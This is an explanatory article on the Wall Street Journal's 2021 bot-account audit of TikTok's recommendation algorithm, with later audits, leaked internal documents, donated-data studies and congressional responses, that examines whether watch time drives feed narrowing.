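# The Wall Street Journal's 2021 Bot-Account Investigation of TikTok's Algorithm

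## What did the Journal do, and what did its bots see?

TikTok is an app for posting and watching short videos. In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal published "Inside TikTok's Algorithm", a 13-minute video about an experiment in which its reporters ran more than 100 automated accounts on the app and recorded what each one saw. The reporters concluded that TikTok could work out a person's interests solely from how long they lingered on each video, and that it then filled their feed with videos matching those interests. One account's feed became almost entirely videos about sadness and depression. Price (2021), in *Wall St. Journal Video Investigation*, listed the video on 22 July under another of its titles, "How TikTok's Algorithm Figures Out Your Deepest Desires". Campaigners and journalists have cited the experiment in arguments about engagement optimisation, the practice of choosing what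 to show people based on how much a company expects it to make them watch, interact and return.

### The feed and its signals

The app opens on the For You feed, where software chooses an endless series of videos for each user. One video fills the screen and repeats until the user swipes to the next. On Facebook and Twitter, much of the feed traditionally came from friends the user had added or accounts they followed. TidBITS's *Wall Street Journal Video Explores TikTok’s Troubling Algorithm* (2021) explained that TikTok does not depend on such connections. A new user who knows nobody on the app gets a full feed from the first minute. *How TikTok’s Algorithm Figures You Out*, a post on the blog kottke.org, said the software decides 90 to 95 percent of what users watch, but gave no source for the estimate.

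Software of this kind is called a recommender system, which predicts how a user will respond to each item and uses those predictions to choose what to show next. TikTok described its own system in a public post, which Tech Brew (2020) covered a year before the Journal's video. According to the post, the system uses what the user does (likes, shares, follows, comments) and information about each video, such as its caption, sound and hashtags. It gives less weight to settings like language and country. It ranks videos by how likely the user is to be interested, shows them, and then ranks again using the user's reactions. The post does not include the actual weights.

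Some of that evidence comes from explicit signals, where users deliberately state a preference by liking a video, following an account or tapping "Not interested". Implicit signals are behaviour from which the system infers interest, such as lingering or skipping. Watch time, meaning how long a user stays on a video, including any rewatching, is an implicit signal. Everyone who uses the app produces it for every video they see, even if they never press like.

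TikTok had already disclosed that it used viewing behavior to recommend videos. Its post said that finishing a longer video was a strong indicator of interest, and that the viewer and creator being in the same country was a weak one. In its report on the Journal's video, the technology news site 9to5Mac said the company officially listed four signals: what a user watches, shares, likes and follows. The Journal added the claim that the first signal is enough by itself to learn a user's interests.

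### How the bots worked

The reporters tested that claim with an audit, which involves feeding a system chosen inputs from outside and recording what it returns. Their inputs came from bot accounts, which researchers also call sock puppets. Each account was run by a program that followed fixed rules.

9to5Mac gave the fullest account of the procedure. The reporters assigned each bot an age, a location and a set of interests. They programmed the interests into the bot but never entered them in the app. TikTok invites new users to pick categories such as pets or travel, and it shows those who decline a general selection of popular videos. The bots therefore started with very popular videos that TikTok's moderators had already vetted. The program checked each video for hashtags related to the bot's interests or, using image-recognition software, for related images. When it found a match, the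 bot stopped scrolling and watched the video, sometimes more than once. It swiped past videos that didn't match.

The bots gathered hundreds of thousands of videos and thumbnail images in this way, according to Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), an American journalists' association. The Journal then sorted them with machine learning and image classification. The project won IRE's Philip Meyer award for 2021, which recognizes empirical methods in journalism.

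The design is strong because the bots' interests were kept secret, so no declared preference can explain why a bot's feed tilts towards one subject. Location might explain a little of the tilt, as Haslam mentioned in *Here's how TikTok's algorithm knows what cat videos to show you* that it played some part in the recommendations, but where a user lives hardly predicts a feed full of depression videos.

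Accounts of the test disagree about whether the Journal's depression bot played every video to the end. In *Auditing TikTok’s Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, a master's thesis from the University of Helsinki, Aarne (2022) writes that the bot watched matching videos twice and all others once, without swiping past any. The timings make that unlikely. The bot got through 224 videos in about 36 minutes, or 9.6 seconds per video. Aarne later ran a bot that did play every video to the end, and it took 5.84 hours to watch about 1,100 videos (a count implied by the percentages in the thesis), or roughly 19 seconds per video. The Journal's bot moved about twice as fast, so it almost certainly cut most videos short. This matters to anyone repeating the test, because a bot that abandons a video after a few seconds gives the system evidence of what to withhold as well as what to recommend.

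Aarne points out that the Journal never published a detailed description of its experiments and their results, so outsiders cannot count how many of the hundred-odd bots behaved like the ones in the video. News reports of the time do not give the rules the Journal's software used to label a video as being about depression, or its error rate. They also mention no control accounts. A control account would be a bot with the same age and location but no programmed interest. It would watch every video the same way, showing what the feed would have contained anyway.

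Both things were feasible in 2021. Bösch and Ricks, in *Strategies for Studying TikTok During the German Election*, describe a project from the same summer and autumn in which 69 automated accounts collected 366,062 videos. They set out the rules, under which the accounts could follow, watch and rewatch, but never like or comment. The project kept one group of accounts non-political, as something like a control. People labelled most of the posts by hand. This was slow, and they had sorted only about 34,000 videos for relevance when Bösch and Ricks wrote. Automated sorting let the Journal handle a very large collection, but readers have to take its labels on trust.

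### The case of kentucky_96

The Journal described at length the history of one bot, kentucky_96, which was programmed with an interest in sadness and depression. According to Aarne, the bot appeared to be a 24-year-old from Kentucky and took its cues from hashtags like #sad, #pain, #anxiety and #depression. The figures for the bot's progress come from 9to5Mac's transcript of the narration in this part of the video.

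The bot saw its first sad video, a 35-second clip about losing people from one's life, less than three minutes in. It was the 15th video, and the bot played it twice. The clip's author, soundtrack, description or hashtags might have held the viewer's attention, and one long view was not enough to determine which. The next sad video, a breakup clip with the hashtag #sad, came about four minutes later, at number 38. The bot also kept watching video 57, about heartbreak and hurt feelings, and video 60, about emotional pain.

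Those clips had lost love in common at least as much as depression, and the system first recommended more videos on love, breakups and dating, starting at about video 80, some 15 minutes in. The bot stopped on a video about mental health, then swiped quickly past others about missing an ex, moving on and keeping a lover's interest. It lingered on one tagged #depression and on others about anxiety. By video 224, after about 36 minutes, videos about depression and mental health struggles outnumbered those about relationships. From then on, the Journal reported, 93 percent of the videos the account received were about sadness or depression.

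The bot watched 224 videos in 36 minutes, an average of just under 10 seconds each. It spent 70 seconds watching video 15 twice, which was 3 percent of its total time and more than seven times the average, even though that average includes the videos it lingered on. TikTok's system could detect such large differences in viewing time. A person who touched the screen only to swipe would produce the same kind of data, without meaning to tell TikTok anything.

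The wrong turn at video 80 is perhaps the most informative part of the story. The system offered a neighbouring subject, then moved off it after a run of quick swipes and a few long stays. This makes it less likely that any long stay on a gloomy clip simply brings up a standard set of gloomy clips. According to 9to5Mac, the bot never pressed "Not interested" and never liked anything, which is evidence that watch time alone can be enough to correct the feed. It doesn't show how watch time ranks against likes and follows. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) traces that comparison through later audits.

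The missing control matters less for this bot than it might. The narrator picks out four sad videos among the first 60, or about 7 percent. Even if he left out a few others, the rise to 93 percent is far too large to be explained by chance or the app's normal supply of sad videos. The labels are a bigger worry. A breakup clip tagged #sad counted as a sad video at number 38, but by number 224 the narrator was contrasting breakup videos with depression videos. The final figure depends on where the software drew that line, and the news reports don't give the number of videos it was based on. Still, even if a quarter of the "sad" labels were wrong, about 70 percent of the feed would have been sad.

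### What happened to the other bots

The Journal called the result a rabbit hole, a stretch of feed dominated by one narrow subject. It is unclear from the news reports how much of a feed one subject had to fill before the reporters used the term. The Journal reported that TikTok had "fully learned" many of the bots' interests in less than two hours, and some in less than 40 minutes, which puts kentucky_96 among the faster cases. "Many" is not an exact count, and the reports do not define "fully learned."

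As the bots' feeds narrowed, they also shifted from videos on any subject with enormous view counts to videos that fewer people had watched. This is partly because of how TikTok distributes new videos. According to Tech Brew, the company first shows a new video to a small group of users and widens the audience only if that group responds well, so a video with narrow appeal may never get many views. Moderators had checked such videos less. *TikTok’s Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*, a summary by the children's-rights charity 5Rights Foundation, listed what the bots saw as they moved away from the mainstream: videos that encouraged eating disorders, sexualised minors or discussed suicide. The US senators Baldwin and Klobuchar (2022) later asked TikTok whether it prioritised moderating videos with more than 10,000 views, and how it handled the rest.

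The lack of control accounts does weaken this finding. TikTok starts new users on unusually popular videos, so the average view count of almost any feed is likely to fall as the feed becomes more personal. A bot with no special interest might have seen a similar but smaller decline. The published material isn't enough to determine how much of the decline came from the narrowing itself.

The Journal reported that feeds also narrowed dramatically for bots with several interests. These bots were somewhat more like real viewers than a bot interested only in sadness, which matters because TikTok objected at the time that the bots did not behave like real people. The news reports don't give the number of interests each of these bots had or the share of the feed each interest ended up with.

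Guillaume Chaslot, a data scientist and former Google engineer, analysed the results for the Journal. According to Global Player's *Down the Rabbit Hole by Design*, he helped write YouTube's recommendation engine. After leaving Google, he set up AlgoTransparency, a website that tracks which videos YouTube recommends. The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022) recounts that he published an analysis a few weeks after the 2016 US presidential election claiming that YouTube's algorithm pushed pro-Trump videos more than pro-Clinton ones. He argued that YouTube takes essentially the same approach as TikTok in a less extreme form, and that TikTok's algorithm can become more powerful and "learn your vulnerabilities much faster".

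An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University rejects the idea that TikTok's algorithm is more advanced than its peers, and calls it a standard recommender system like those on every major platform. A standard system can still learn quickly if it gets evidence quickly, and kentucky_96 supplied 224 reactions in 36 minutes. Someone watching ten-minute videos on YouTube would have supplied three or four. Chaslot's word "vulnerabilities" doesn't fit kentucky_96, because a bot has none, and the system found only a list of hashtags. The test cannot show whether a person who lingers on a sad video is vulnerable, curious or just slow to swipe.

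### The reports of September and December 2021

The Journal published two further investigations of TikTok that year, and people often cite all three as if they were one. "How TikTok Serves Up Sex and Drug Videos to Minors" appeared on 8 September. The reporters created dozens of automated accounts registered as users aged 13 to 15. The more an account lingered on sexual videos, the more of them it received, and IBTimes' *How TikTok’s Algorithm Traps Minors Into Sex, Drugs Video Loops* reports that at one point more than 90 percent of one account's feed concerned bondage and sex. A subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee (2021) cited the Journal's September article when it wrote to TikTok in November about the safety of children on the app.

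The third report, "'The Corpse Bride Diet': How TikTok Inundates Teens With Eating-Disorder Videos", followed on 17 December. According to Psychiatry Redefined, 12 of the more than 100 accounts were bots that the reporters had registered as 13-year-olds. These bots first spent time on videos about alcohol, gambling and weight loss, then switched to weight loss alone, and the number of weight-loss videos in their feeds rose sharply. In their letter, Baldwin and Klobuchar summarised the report as finding that the bots received tens of thousands of weight-loss videos within a few weeks of joining.

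The Journal's July video and its September and December reports covered different tests. For the video, the Journal tested how TikTok's system discovers an interest that a user hasn't declared, and its best-documented bot had the profile of an adult. For the later reports, it tested what TikTok would show to accounts that the company had reason to regard as children's. The tests are easy to merge because the Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok’s Dangerously Addictive Algorithm* presents the 13-minute video and the later findings on sex, drugs and extreme dieting as a single project, and Aarne also treats the later articles as products of the same investigation. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026) keeps them separate, and cites the July work only for how quickly TikTok inferred interests and for the narrowing that followed.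 The figures are also easy to confuse, because two of the reports describe a feed that was more than 90 percent one subject. The 93 percent figure refers to videos about sadness in the feed of the apparent 24-year-old, and the Journal did not report it for a child's account.

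## Is watch time the signal that matters most?

The history of kentucky_96 supports the limited claim that watch time is enough to reveal an interest. People often cite the Journal's video for the larger claim that watch time counts for more than likes, follows and shares. A signal is sufficient if a recommender system can find an interest from it alone, and dominant if it shapes the feed more than the other signals do when a user gives all of them. Watch time could be sufficient without being dominant, so the account's history doesn't establish the larger claim.

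The Journal's bots lingered on different subjects, so they could show that lingering is enough to shape a feed. To show that it matters more than other signals, the reporters would have needed bots that also liked videos or followed accounts. They could have had a bot linger on dog videos and like car videos, for example, then checked which subject took over its feed. The news reports describe no such bot. The account kentucky_96 never liked anything, and *How TikTok's Algorithm Figures You Out* mentions only watching and rewatching. The Journal never published the other bots' rules, so some of them may have liked videos or followed accounts, but the investigation has not produced a comparison of signals.

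Some later summaries overstated the Journal's finding. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the reporters had determined that the algorithm gave the heaviest weights to watch time, repeat viewings and pauses. Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok's seemingly all-knowing algorithm* called watch time the most important element the Journal found. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) was more careful, saying that watch time alone gives the algorithm a strong signal, which is the most the bot experiment can support.

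### The formula in "TikTok Algo 101"

Better evidence about the weights seemed to arrive five months after the video. Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, a New York Times column from December 2021, described an internal document that TikTok's engineers in Beijing had written for non-technical colleagues. According to Gizmodo, its title was "TikTok Algo 101". An employee who was disturbed by the app's tendency to push users towards "sad" content had leaked it, and a TikTok spokesperson confirmed that it was authentic. It gave a formula for scoring videos, and the system returns the ones with the highest scores:

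P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play

The Times did not define the terms, so all the definitions in circulation are outside readings. *What Makes TikTok Tick* offers the most natural one:

- P_like, P_comment and P_play are the predicted chances that a given user will like the video, comment on it, or play it at all.
- E_playtime is the estimated time that the user will spend watching it.
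- Each V is the value that TikTok places on that outcome.

Gizmodo instead read "playtime" as the video's length, and the like and comment terms as the numbers of likes and comments the video already had. That reading is less plausible, because a score based only on a video's length and public totals would rank videos in the same order for everyone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that TikTok values a like at 10 points, a comment at 20, each second of viewing at 0.1 and a play at 1. The system is choosing between two videos for one user.

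| Term | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 |
| Comment | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 |
| Viewing time | 8 seconds × 0.1 = 0.8 | 30 seconds × 0.1 = 3.0 |
| Play | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Score | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The user is five times as likely to like video A, but video B wins because the user is expected to watch it for 22 seconds longer. Video A would win if the weights made a like worth more than 27.5 points, or about four and a half minutes of viewing. The real weights are secret, and the document called the formula "highly simplified". The document therefore confirms that viewing time counts towards the score, but doesn't show whether it counts the most.

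The formula also suggests that a bot that never presses like is a poor test of whether watch time matters most. After a few hundred videos, the system would presumably predict a near-zero chance of a like for any video it might show the bot. The like term would then hardly affect the ranking, however much TikTok valued likes, and viewing time would decide the order almost by default. The same formula might produce a very different feed for a person who likes one video in ten.

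Smith listed four main goals for the algorithm: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. But the company's "ultimate goal", according to the document, was to add daily active users. Smith's column, as quoted by Gizmodo, said the system optimised for two closely related measures, "retention" (whether a user comes back) and "time spent". Watch time is therefore part of what the company wants, as well as evidence from past viewing of what a user will watch.

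Showing users more of the same kind of video is not always the best way to increase watch time. Popular Science reported that TikTok's engineers knew a user who saw only one type of video would grow bored and leave. They proposed showing more videos from creators the user seemed to like and setting a daily limit on videos with the same tags. A strict limit seems inconsistent with kentucky_96's eventual feed. TikTok may not have adopted the limit by July 2021, or it may have counted #sad, #pain and #anxiety as different subjects.

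### Follows came first in 2021

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, made the comparison missing from the Journal's test. Between late June and mid-August 2021, they ran pairs of bot accounts on TikTok's website. One bot in each pair liked certain videos, followed creators or watched some videos for longer, while the other only scrolled. Each pair completed about 20 runs, and Boeker and Urman measured how quickly the two feeds diverged.

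Even bots that behaved identically shared only about a third of their videos, so the researchers needed a baseline. When both bots in a pair only scrolled, the share of videos that differed grew by an average of 0.59 percentage points per run. It grew by 0.92 points when one bot liked videos, 0.98 when one watched some videos for longer, and 1.59 when one followed creators. Following was clearly the strongest signal. The paper's abstract ranks likes second, but its results and conclusion rank watch time second. The 0.06-point gap between the two is too small to support either order.

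Boeker and Urman wrote that they could not confirm the Journal's findings because following accounts had more influence than any other factor they tested. Their result contradicts only the claim that watch time matters most. Some of their bots only watched certain videos for longer, and their feeds still diverged from their twins' feeds faster than the baseline. This is consistent with the Journal's finding that watch time alone is enough to shape a feed.

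Any such ranking depends on how often the bots perform each action. The bots that tested following followed one creator every other run, or about ten in all, while in half of the watching tests a bot picked ten videos a run to watch for longer. One follow therefore had far more effect than one long view. But most people follow accounts occasionally and watch videos constantly. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants who shared their viewing histories saw an average of 332 videos a day. A weak signal that a user gives 332 times a day could easily shape the feed more than a strong one given once a week.

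Donated data, which are viewing histories that real users obtain from the platform and give to researchers, reflect those everyday proportions. Vombatkere and colleagues analysed the first 1,000 videos in the histories of 220 users. They labelled a video as personalised if it was linked to the user's past in certain ways, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked or watched to the end. Users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14 percent of their videos, compared with 3 percent for those with the least personalised feeds, and had watched 93 percent of the average video, compared with 84 percent. Vombatkere and colleagues rated likes and follows as high-impact factors and watch time as a medium one.

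That ranking is weaker than it looks, because likes and follows were part of the test for whether a video was personalised. Someone who likes many videos has more chances to have a video labelled personalised, even if TikTok ignores every like. Watching to the end was also part of the test, but nearly everyone did it often, so it could do less to separate the groups.

Masood and colleagues used donated data to test whether a like immediately brings in similar videos. If it does, the videos shown after a like should resemble the liked video more than those shown before it. Across about 83,000 likes and 40,000 shares, the later videos were less similar, whether the team compared 10, 50 or 100 videos on each side. This result makes a large, immediate effect unlikely, though a like could still have a slow effect. One explanation they offer is that people tend to press like after a run of similar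 videos. The team did not run the same test for long views.

### The 2025 replication

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, by Matej Mosnar and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia, repeated the 2021 comparison in January and February 2025. The researchers again used TikTok's website and paired each active bot with a control bot. Each bot went through 250 videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart.

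The liking bots liked ten random videos per session, or any video with a hashtag from a list of popular interests (food, gaming, pets), or any video by one of 30 top creators. The following bots followed five or ten random creators per session. The watching bots spent longer on 25 random videos, or on videos that matched the list, than on the rest. In one test they played each matching video four times.

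The researchers concluded that watching was now the strongest signal and following the second strongest. In the 2021 ranking, following had come first and watching second. Liking worked as a signal only when the bots liked videos on chosen subjects. Playing a video four times had a strong effect on the feed, but playing it twice had only slightly more effect than playing it once.

This ranking is based mainly on hashtags. The team checked whether the hashtags on the active bot's videos overlapped less with its twin's in the last 125 videos than in the first 125. The overlap fell by 2.1 percentage points for bots that lingered on random videos and by 1.4 for bots that lingered on videos chosen by subject. It stayed level or rose for bots that liked videos or followed accounts.

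Other measures from the same experiment showed different results. The team also tracked the view counts of the videos each bot was shown, which usually fall as a feed narrows. View counts fell by 67 percent for bots that liked or followed at random, compared with 18 percent for their controls. They fell by only 2 percent for bots that lingered at random, compared with 38 percent for their controls. By this measure, likes and follows had a large effect, while watching had no effect or even the opposite of the expected effect.

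A third measure, the share of videos that carried the listed hashtags, rose steadily for watching bots but fell at first for liking bots. After about 1,000 videos, the liking bots' share rose sharply and overtook that of the watching bots. Each account was designed to see only about 1,000 videos in total, so this late rise must be based on very little data unless the count combines several accounts.

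A more basic problem with the comparison is that TikTok's recommender may never have received many of the bots' likes and follows. After the experiment, the researchers used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records of the bots' activity. The records matched the bots' viewing histories almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. If the recommender didn't receive them, the liking and following bots were effectively extra control bots, and watching had the strongest effect only because the other signals weren't tested. The large fall in popularity after random likes and follows hints that some of them did register, though it could also mean that popularity is a very noisy measure.

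Tests on the mobile app should avoid this problem. Earlier studies mainly used the website, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) introduced a method for running bot accounts on the app.

### How long do an audit's findings last?

Mosnar's team repeated some of its tests with new accounts and reached the same conclusions, so the results were stable over a short period. But the ranking had changed in the three and a half years since Boeker and Urman's experiment. Neither team tested at regular intervals, so the date of the change can't be determined, and the cause is hard to identify. TikTok may have altered its system, but the videos on the app had also changed, and the website showed far more advertisements and livestreams.

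The Slovak researchers also changed the method. They found that some bots in the earlier studies had watched videos matching their assigned interests for less time than other videos, which would have misled the system about those interests, and they corrected this. They also had to rebuild much of the software, because the code from one study was incomplete and the code from another was unavailable. The work took about nine person-months.

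Boeker and Urman warned that their findings might hold only for a short time. They saw signs of change during the experiment, when the differences between paired feeds dropped regularly around weekends. They attributed the drops to software updates and corrected for them, but had no direct evidence of the cause.

An audit measures one version of the system, with the videos available at the time and a particular set of bots. The Journal's claim that watch time is sufficient has held up fairly well, since teams using different bots found in 2021 and again in 2025 that watching alone could change a feed. Its figures for speed and concentration describe the summer of 2021 and are not a reliable description of the app today. A single audit cannot establish that watch time matters most, because the answer changes with the measure and the number of actions, and may also depend on whether the bot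 uses the website or the app.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, had completed a deal with non-Chinese investors to form a new entity for the app's US business. In an announcement on the website of the investment firm Silver Lake, the joint venture said it would "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on US user data. In the leaked formula, retraining would change the predictions (P and E) for American users, but the venture could leave the values (V) unchanged.

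It is not clear how far the retraining has gone. US Senator Markey (2026) wrote to the venture's president on 29 May that ByteDance was licensing its algorithm to the venture, and that the venture had published no timeline or status update for the retraining. He asked whether the retraining would cover the whole core system or only parts of it, and whether the data would include users' behaviour or just their profiles. Without those answers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the system American users now have treats watch time differently from the one the Journal tested.

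## Do real people's feeds narrow as the bots' feeds did?

When the Journal released its video, TikTok replied that the bots' behaviour wasn't representative of real users, 9to5Mac reported. That is a good argument, because the account kentucky_96 lingered on sad videos and swiped past most other things. A person who lingers on a breakup clip may also watch football, recipes and stand-up comedy, which helps keep the feed mixed. People also get bored, cheer up or put the phone down, while a bot keeps applying the same rule. If a feed reflects what its user does, a feed in which 93 percent of the videos are sad may show only what happens to a user who watches nothing else.

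The Journal could partly answer this objection, because feeds also narrowed for its bots with several interests. But those interests never changed or faded, so testing the objection properly requires evidence from real users.

### TikTok's replies and promises

TikTok repeated the objection on 26 October 2021, at its first appearance before Congress. *Protecting Kids Online* (2024), the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record of the hearing, records that two senators cited the Journal. Amy Klobuchar asked whether TikTok had stopped its algorithm from pushing young users towards videos that glorified eating disorders, drugs and violence. Michael Beckerman, TikTok's head of public policy for the Americas, said it had, but disagreed with how the Journal had run its test. John Thune asked about an article on how the algorithm served sex and drug videos to minors. Beckerman disputed that this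 was "an authentic experience that an actual user would have".

Thune's question was about the Journal's September report on accounts posing as teenagers. He almost quoted its headline, and Klobuchar's written follow-up cites the same report. So Beckerman was not talking about kentucky_96, though his objection applies to any bot that follows a fixed rule. Thune also promoted his Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which would let people use a platform without being "manipulated by opaque algorithms".

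In a written question about the July investigation, Senator Rick Scott asked whether TikTok's algorithms harmed users and whether the company had studied this. TikTok answered that it researched various safety topics and would be happy to discuss the findings with his office. In a written answer to Senator Mike Lee about the September report, the company said that bots did not "represent true user behavior or experience", but that it was exploring new automated models to deal with the problem for younger users. Neither answer gave a figure for how concentrated real users' feeds were, although TikTok had the viewing histories to calculate one.

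On 16 December 2021, the day before the Journal's eating-disorder report, TikTok announced changes in a post titled *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations*. It was testing ways to break up runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness and breakups. It was also trying to detect feeds dominated by a few subjects, such as loneliness or weight loss, and it planned a filter for words and hashtags that a user didn't want to see. TikTok conceded that a kind of video may be harmless on its own but "problematic if viewed in clusters". TikTok would have little need to break up clusters that only bots saw, so the post weakens the company's objection, but it gives no figure for how many people saw them.

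TikTok's existing safeguards would have done little to vary kentucky_96's feed. According to the post, the system never showed two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound, but different creators can post sad videos with different sounds. Marking a video "Not interested" similarly skipped future videos from its creator or with its sound. In February 2022 Baldwin and Klobuchar asked TikTok when the promised changes would arrive, which users would get them, and how the company would judge whether they worked.

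### What real viewing histories show

Vombatkere and colleagues, who compared likes and watch time using donated data, also estimated how much of a real feed is personalised. Just over half of the videos they analysed had some link to the user's earlier behaviour. To see how many links arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the videos among users and found that 20 percent still had a link. They concluded that TikTok was exploiting users' known interests in 30 to 50 percent of the videos it showed them. The share levelled off after about the first 100 videos.

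The researchers also ran five bots around the start of 2023. Some treated every video alike, and others chose at random whether to watch, skip, like or follow. Only 31 percent of the videos these bots saw were linked to the bots' earlier behaviour, so people's feeds were more personalised than the bots' feeds. Whether bots exaggerate personalisation therefore depends on the rule they follow.

These figures are several years old, and a personalised feed isn't necessarily narrow. Someone with ten hobbies could have an entirely personalised feed that is very varied. Masood and colleagues came closer to measuring narrowness. In the donated histories they studied, users spent much of their watch time on a few clusters of similar videos over short periods, but the clusters changed, and over longer periods the same users watched a much broader range. A real person's feed might therefore resemble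 kentucky_96's over an evening but not over a month. The average number of likes on recommended videos also fell steadily over time, which suggests that the fall in view counts in the Journal's test wasn't limited to bots.

The Washington Post published two analyses of viewing histories donated by TikTok users in 2025. For the first, in October, more than 1,100 volunteers shared six months of their history, according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025). New users started with general music videos and their feeds then grew more specific, according to a summary by FlowingData, a data visualisation website.

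The second analysis, from December, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?*, examined how hard it is to get rid of a subject. The Post used the viewing histories of nearly 900 American users and sorted 14.8 million videos by subject, using keywords in their transcripts and on-screen text. For each video on a subject, it compared the number of similar videos in the 50 before it and the 50 after it, then averaged the change separately for videos that users had watched almost to the end and videos they had skipped. On average, skipping 1.3 videos about cats or politics undid the effect of watching one, while for mental health it took 2.2 skips.

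Taken at face value, these averages mean that a user who finishes 31 percent of the mental health videos in their feed and skips the rest will keep seeing as many as before. For cat videos, the user would have to finish 43 percent. This is relevant to TikTok's objection because mental health videos stay in the first user's feed even though that user skips more than two-thirds of them, which is nothing like how kentucky_96 behaved.

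Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that mental health videos may persist in feeds because people want them only some of the time. InsideHook's *Why Do Some TikTok Topics Linger Longer Than Others?* noted that skincare also persisted more than politics or Taylor Swift in the Post's analysis. Mental health videos could therefore persist even if the algorithm doesn't single out distress.

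The Post also found that watching clips about romantic relationships made real users more likely to encounter mental health videos. The feed of the bot kentucky_96 shifted in much the same way, from videos about breakups to videos about depression.

Amy Russell, 35, the user whom the Post described in most detail, had learned about ADHD from TikTok and then couldn't get the subject out of her feed. She said it felt like a rabbit hole, but only about one in 11 of her videos concerned mental health, far below the bot's 93 percent. At the average of 332 videos a day that Masood's participants saw, that would still be about 30 mental health videos daily.

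A TikTok spokesperson called the Post's method incomplete and said it didn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works". The method does have a weakness, because people aren't assigned videos at random. Someone who finishes a video about ADHD may also search for the subject or follow the video's creator that evening, and the whole increase would still be attributed to that one video. TikTok's criticism would be more convincing if the company had published its own figures.

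### What TikTok's employees saw

Some of TikTok's own tests became public in October 2024, when Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and filed a complaint with faulty redactions. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), an NPR report, describes the redacted passages, which Kentucky Public Radio recovered by copying and pasting the text. TikTok employees had used test accounts to see how quickly they fell into what the company called negative filter bubbles. One followed several accounts devoted to "painhub" and "sadnotes" and wrote that "it took me 20 mins to drop into 'negative' filter bubble". The employee had started in good spirits but reported that the density of negative videos lowered their mood. Another employee noticed many videos that mentioned suicide.

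The employee's feed narrowed in 20 minutes, close to kentucky_96's 36, but the employee followed sad accounts, while kentucky_96 only lingered on videos. The employee was also looking for a bubble, and so was behaving rather like a bot. The test confirms that a person can produce such a feed, but it doesn't show that ordinary use does.

A separate internal document comes closer to that claim. According to it, half an hour of continuous use is enough to put a user in a filter bubble. But TikTok defined a filter bubble in terms of information and opinions that reinforce a user's beliefs, and the published passage gives no threshold or number of users. TikTok said the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. Still, employees had warned in 2020 that the app "can serve potentially harmful content expeditiously", so the Journal's result can't have completely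 surprised the company.

### Can a user get rid of a subject?

Levi Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University tested TikTok's controls in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, the 2026 study that ran bots on the mobile app. Their main innovation was a way to clone accounts. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about one account's viewing, altered it to look like it came from a new account, and sent it again. The new account acquired the old one's history without playing any videos. In a trial, four clones and their original received similar shares of cooking videos, well above those of three fresh accounts. The researchers could then give accounts with the same history different instructions and compare the results.

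They chose three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting) and ran the experiment five times for each. Each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, a bot searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through the For You feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. ChatGPT labeled videos as on or off topic, and its labels matched those of human raters about 95 percent of the time.

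The paper reports that, of 200 videos, 89 each were on topic for cooking and sports betting, and 76 for fitness. Accounts that skipped everything saw 17 cooking videos and three on each of the other topics. The Journal's bots never searched for anything, so this phase can't show how fast lingering alone would have worked. Even with the head start from searching, each topic stayed below half of the feed. In a smaller trial with cooking, cloned accounts kept watching the topic for another 200 videos, but only 30.5 percent of the videos they received were about it. These bots stuck to one topic as consistently as kentucky_96 did, so watching that way doesn't always produce a feed like kentucky_96's. TikTok may have changed the system since 2021, or these topics may behave differently from sadness.

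Another bot audit supports the second possibility. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the app amplified every interest they tested, but some much more than others. The variety in the bots' feeds declined gradually but didn't disappear.

In the second phase of Kaplan's experiment, the cloned bots tried to remove the topic from their feeds. Some skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not interested", an option users reach through the share menu or a long press. Both methods worked. In the cooking trial, skipping cut the topic's share from 30.5 to 16 percent, while "Not interested" cut it to 4.75 percent, about the level of an account with no history. Marking a video "Not interested" therefore outweighed having watched it.

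In the third phase, some bots went back to watching videos on the topic while their twins continued to reject them. The researchers recorded a relapse when a bot that had gone back received significantly more of these videos than its twin.

| Topic | "Not interested" worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
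| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A user who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them, but a relapse is a problem for someone who is trying to avoid a subject and has a weak moment. "Not interested" seems to offer more protection than skipping, with five relapses in fifteen runs against eleven. This may be partly because bots that had nearly eliminated a topic had few videos left to relapse on. With five runs per topic, the differences between topics are uncertain.

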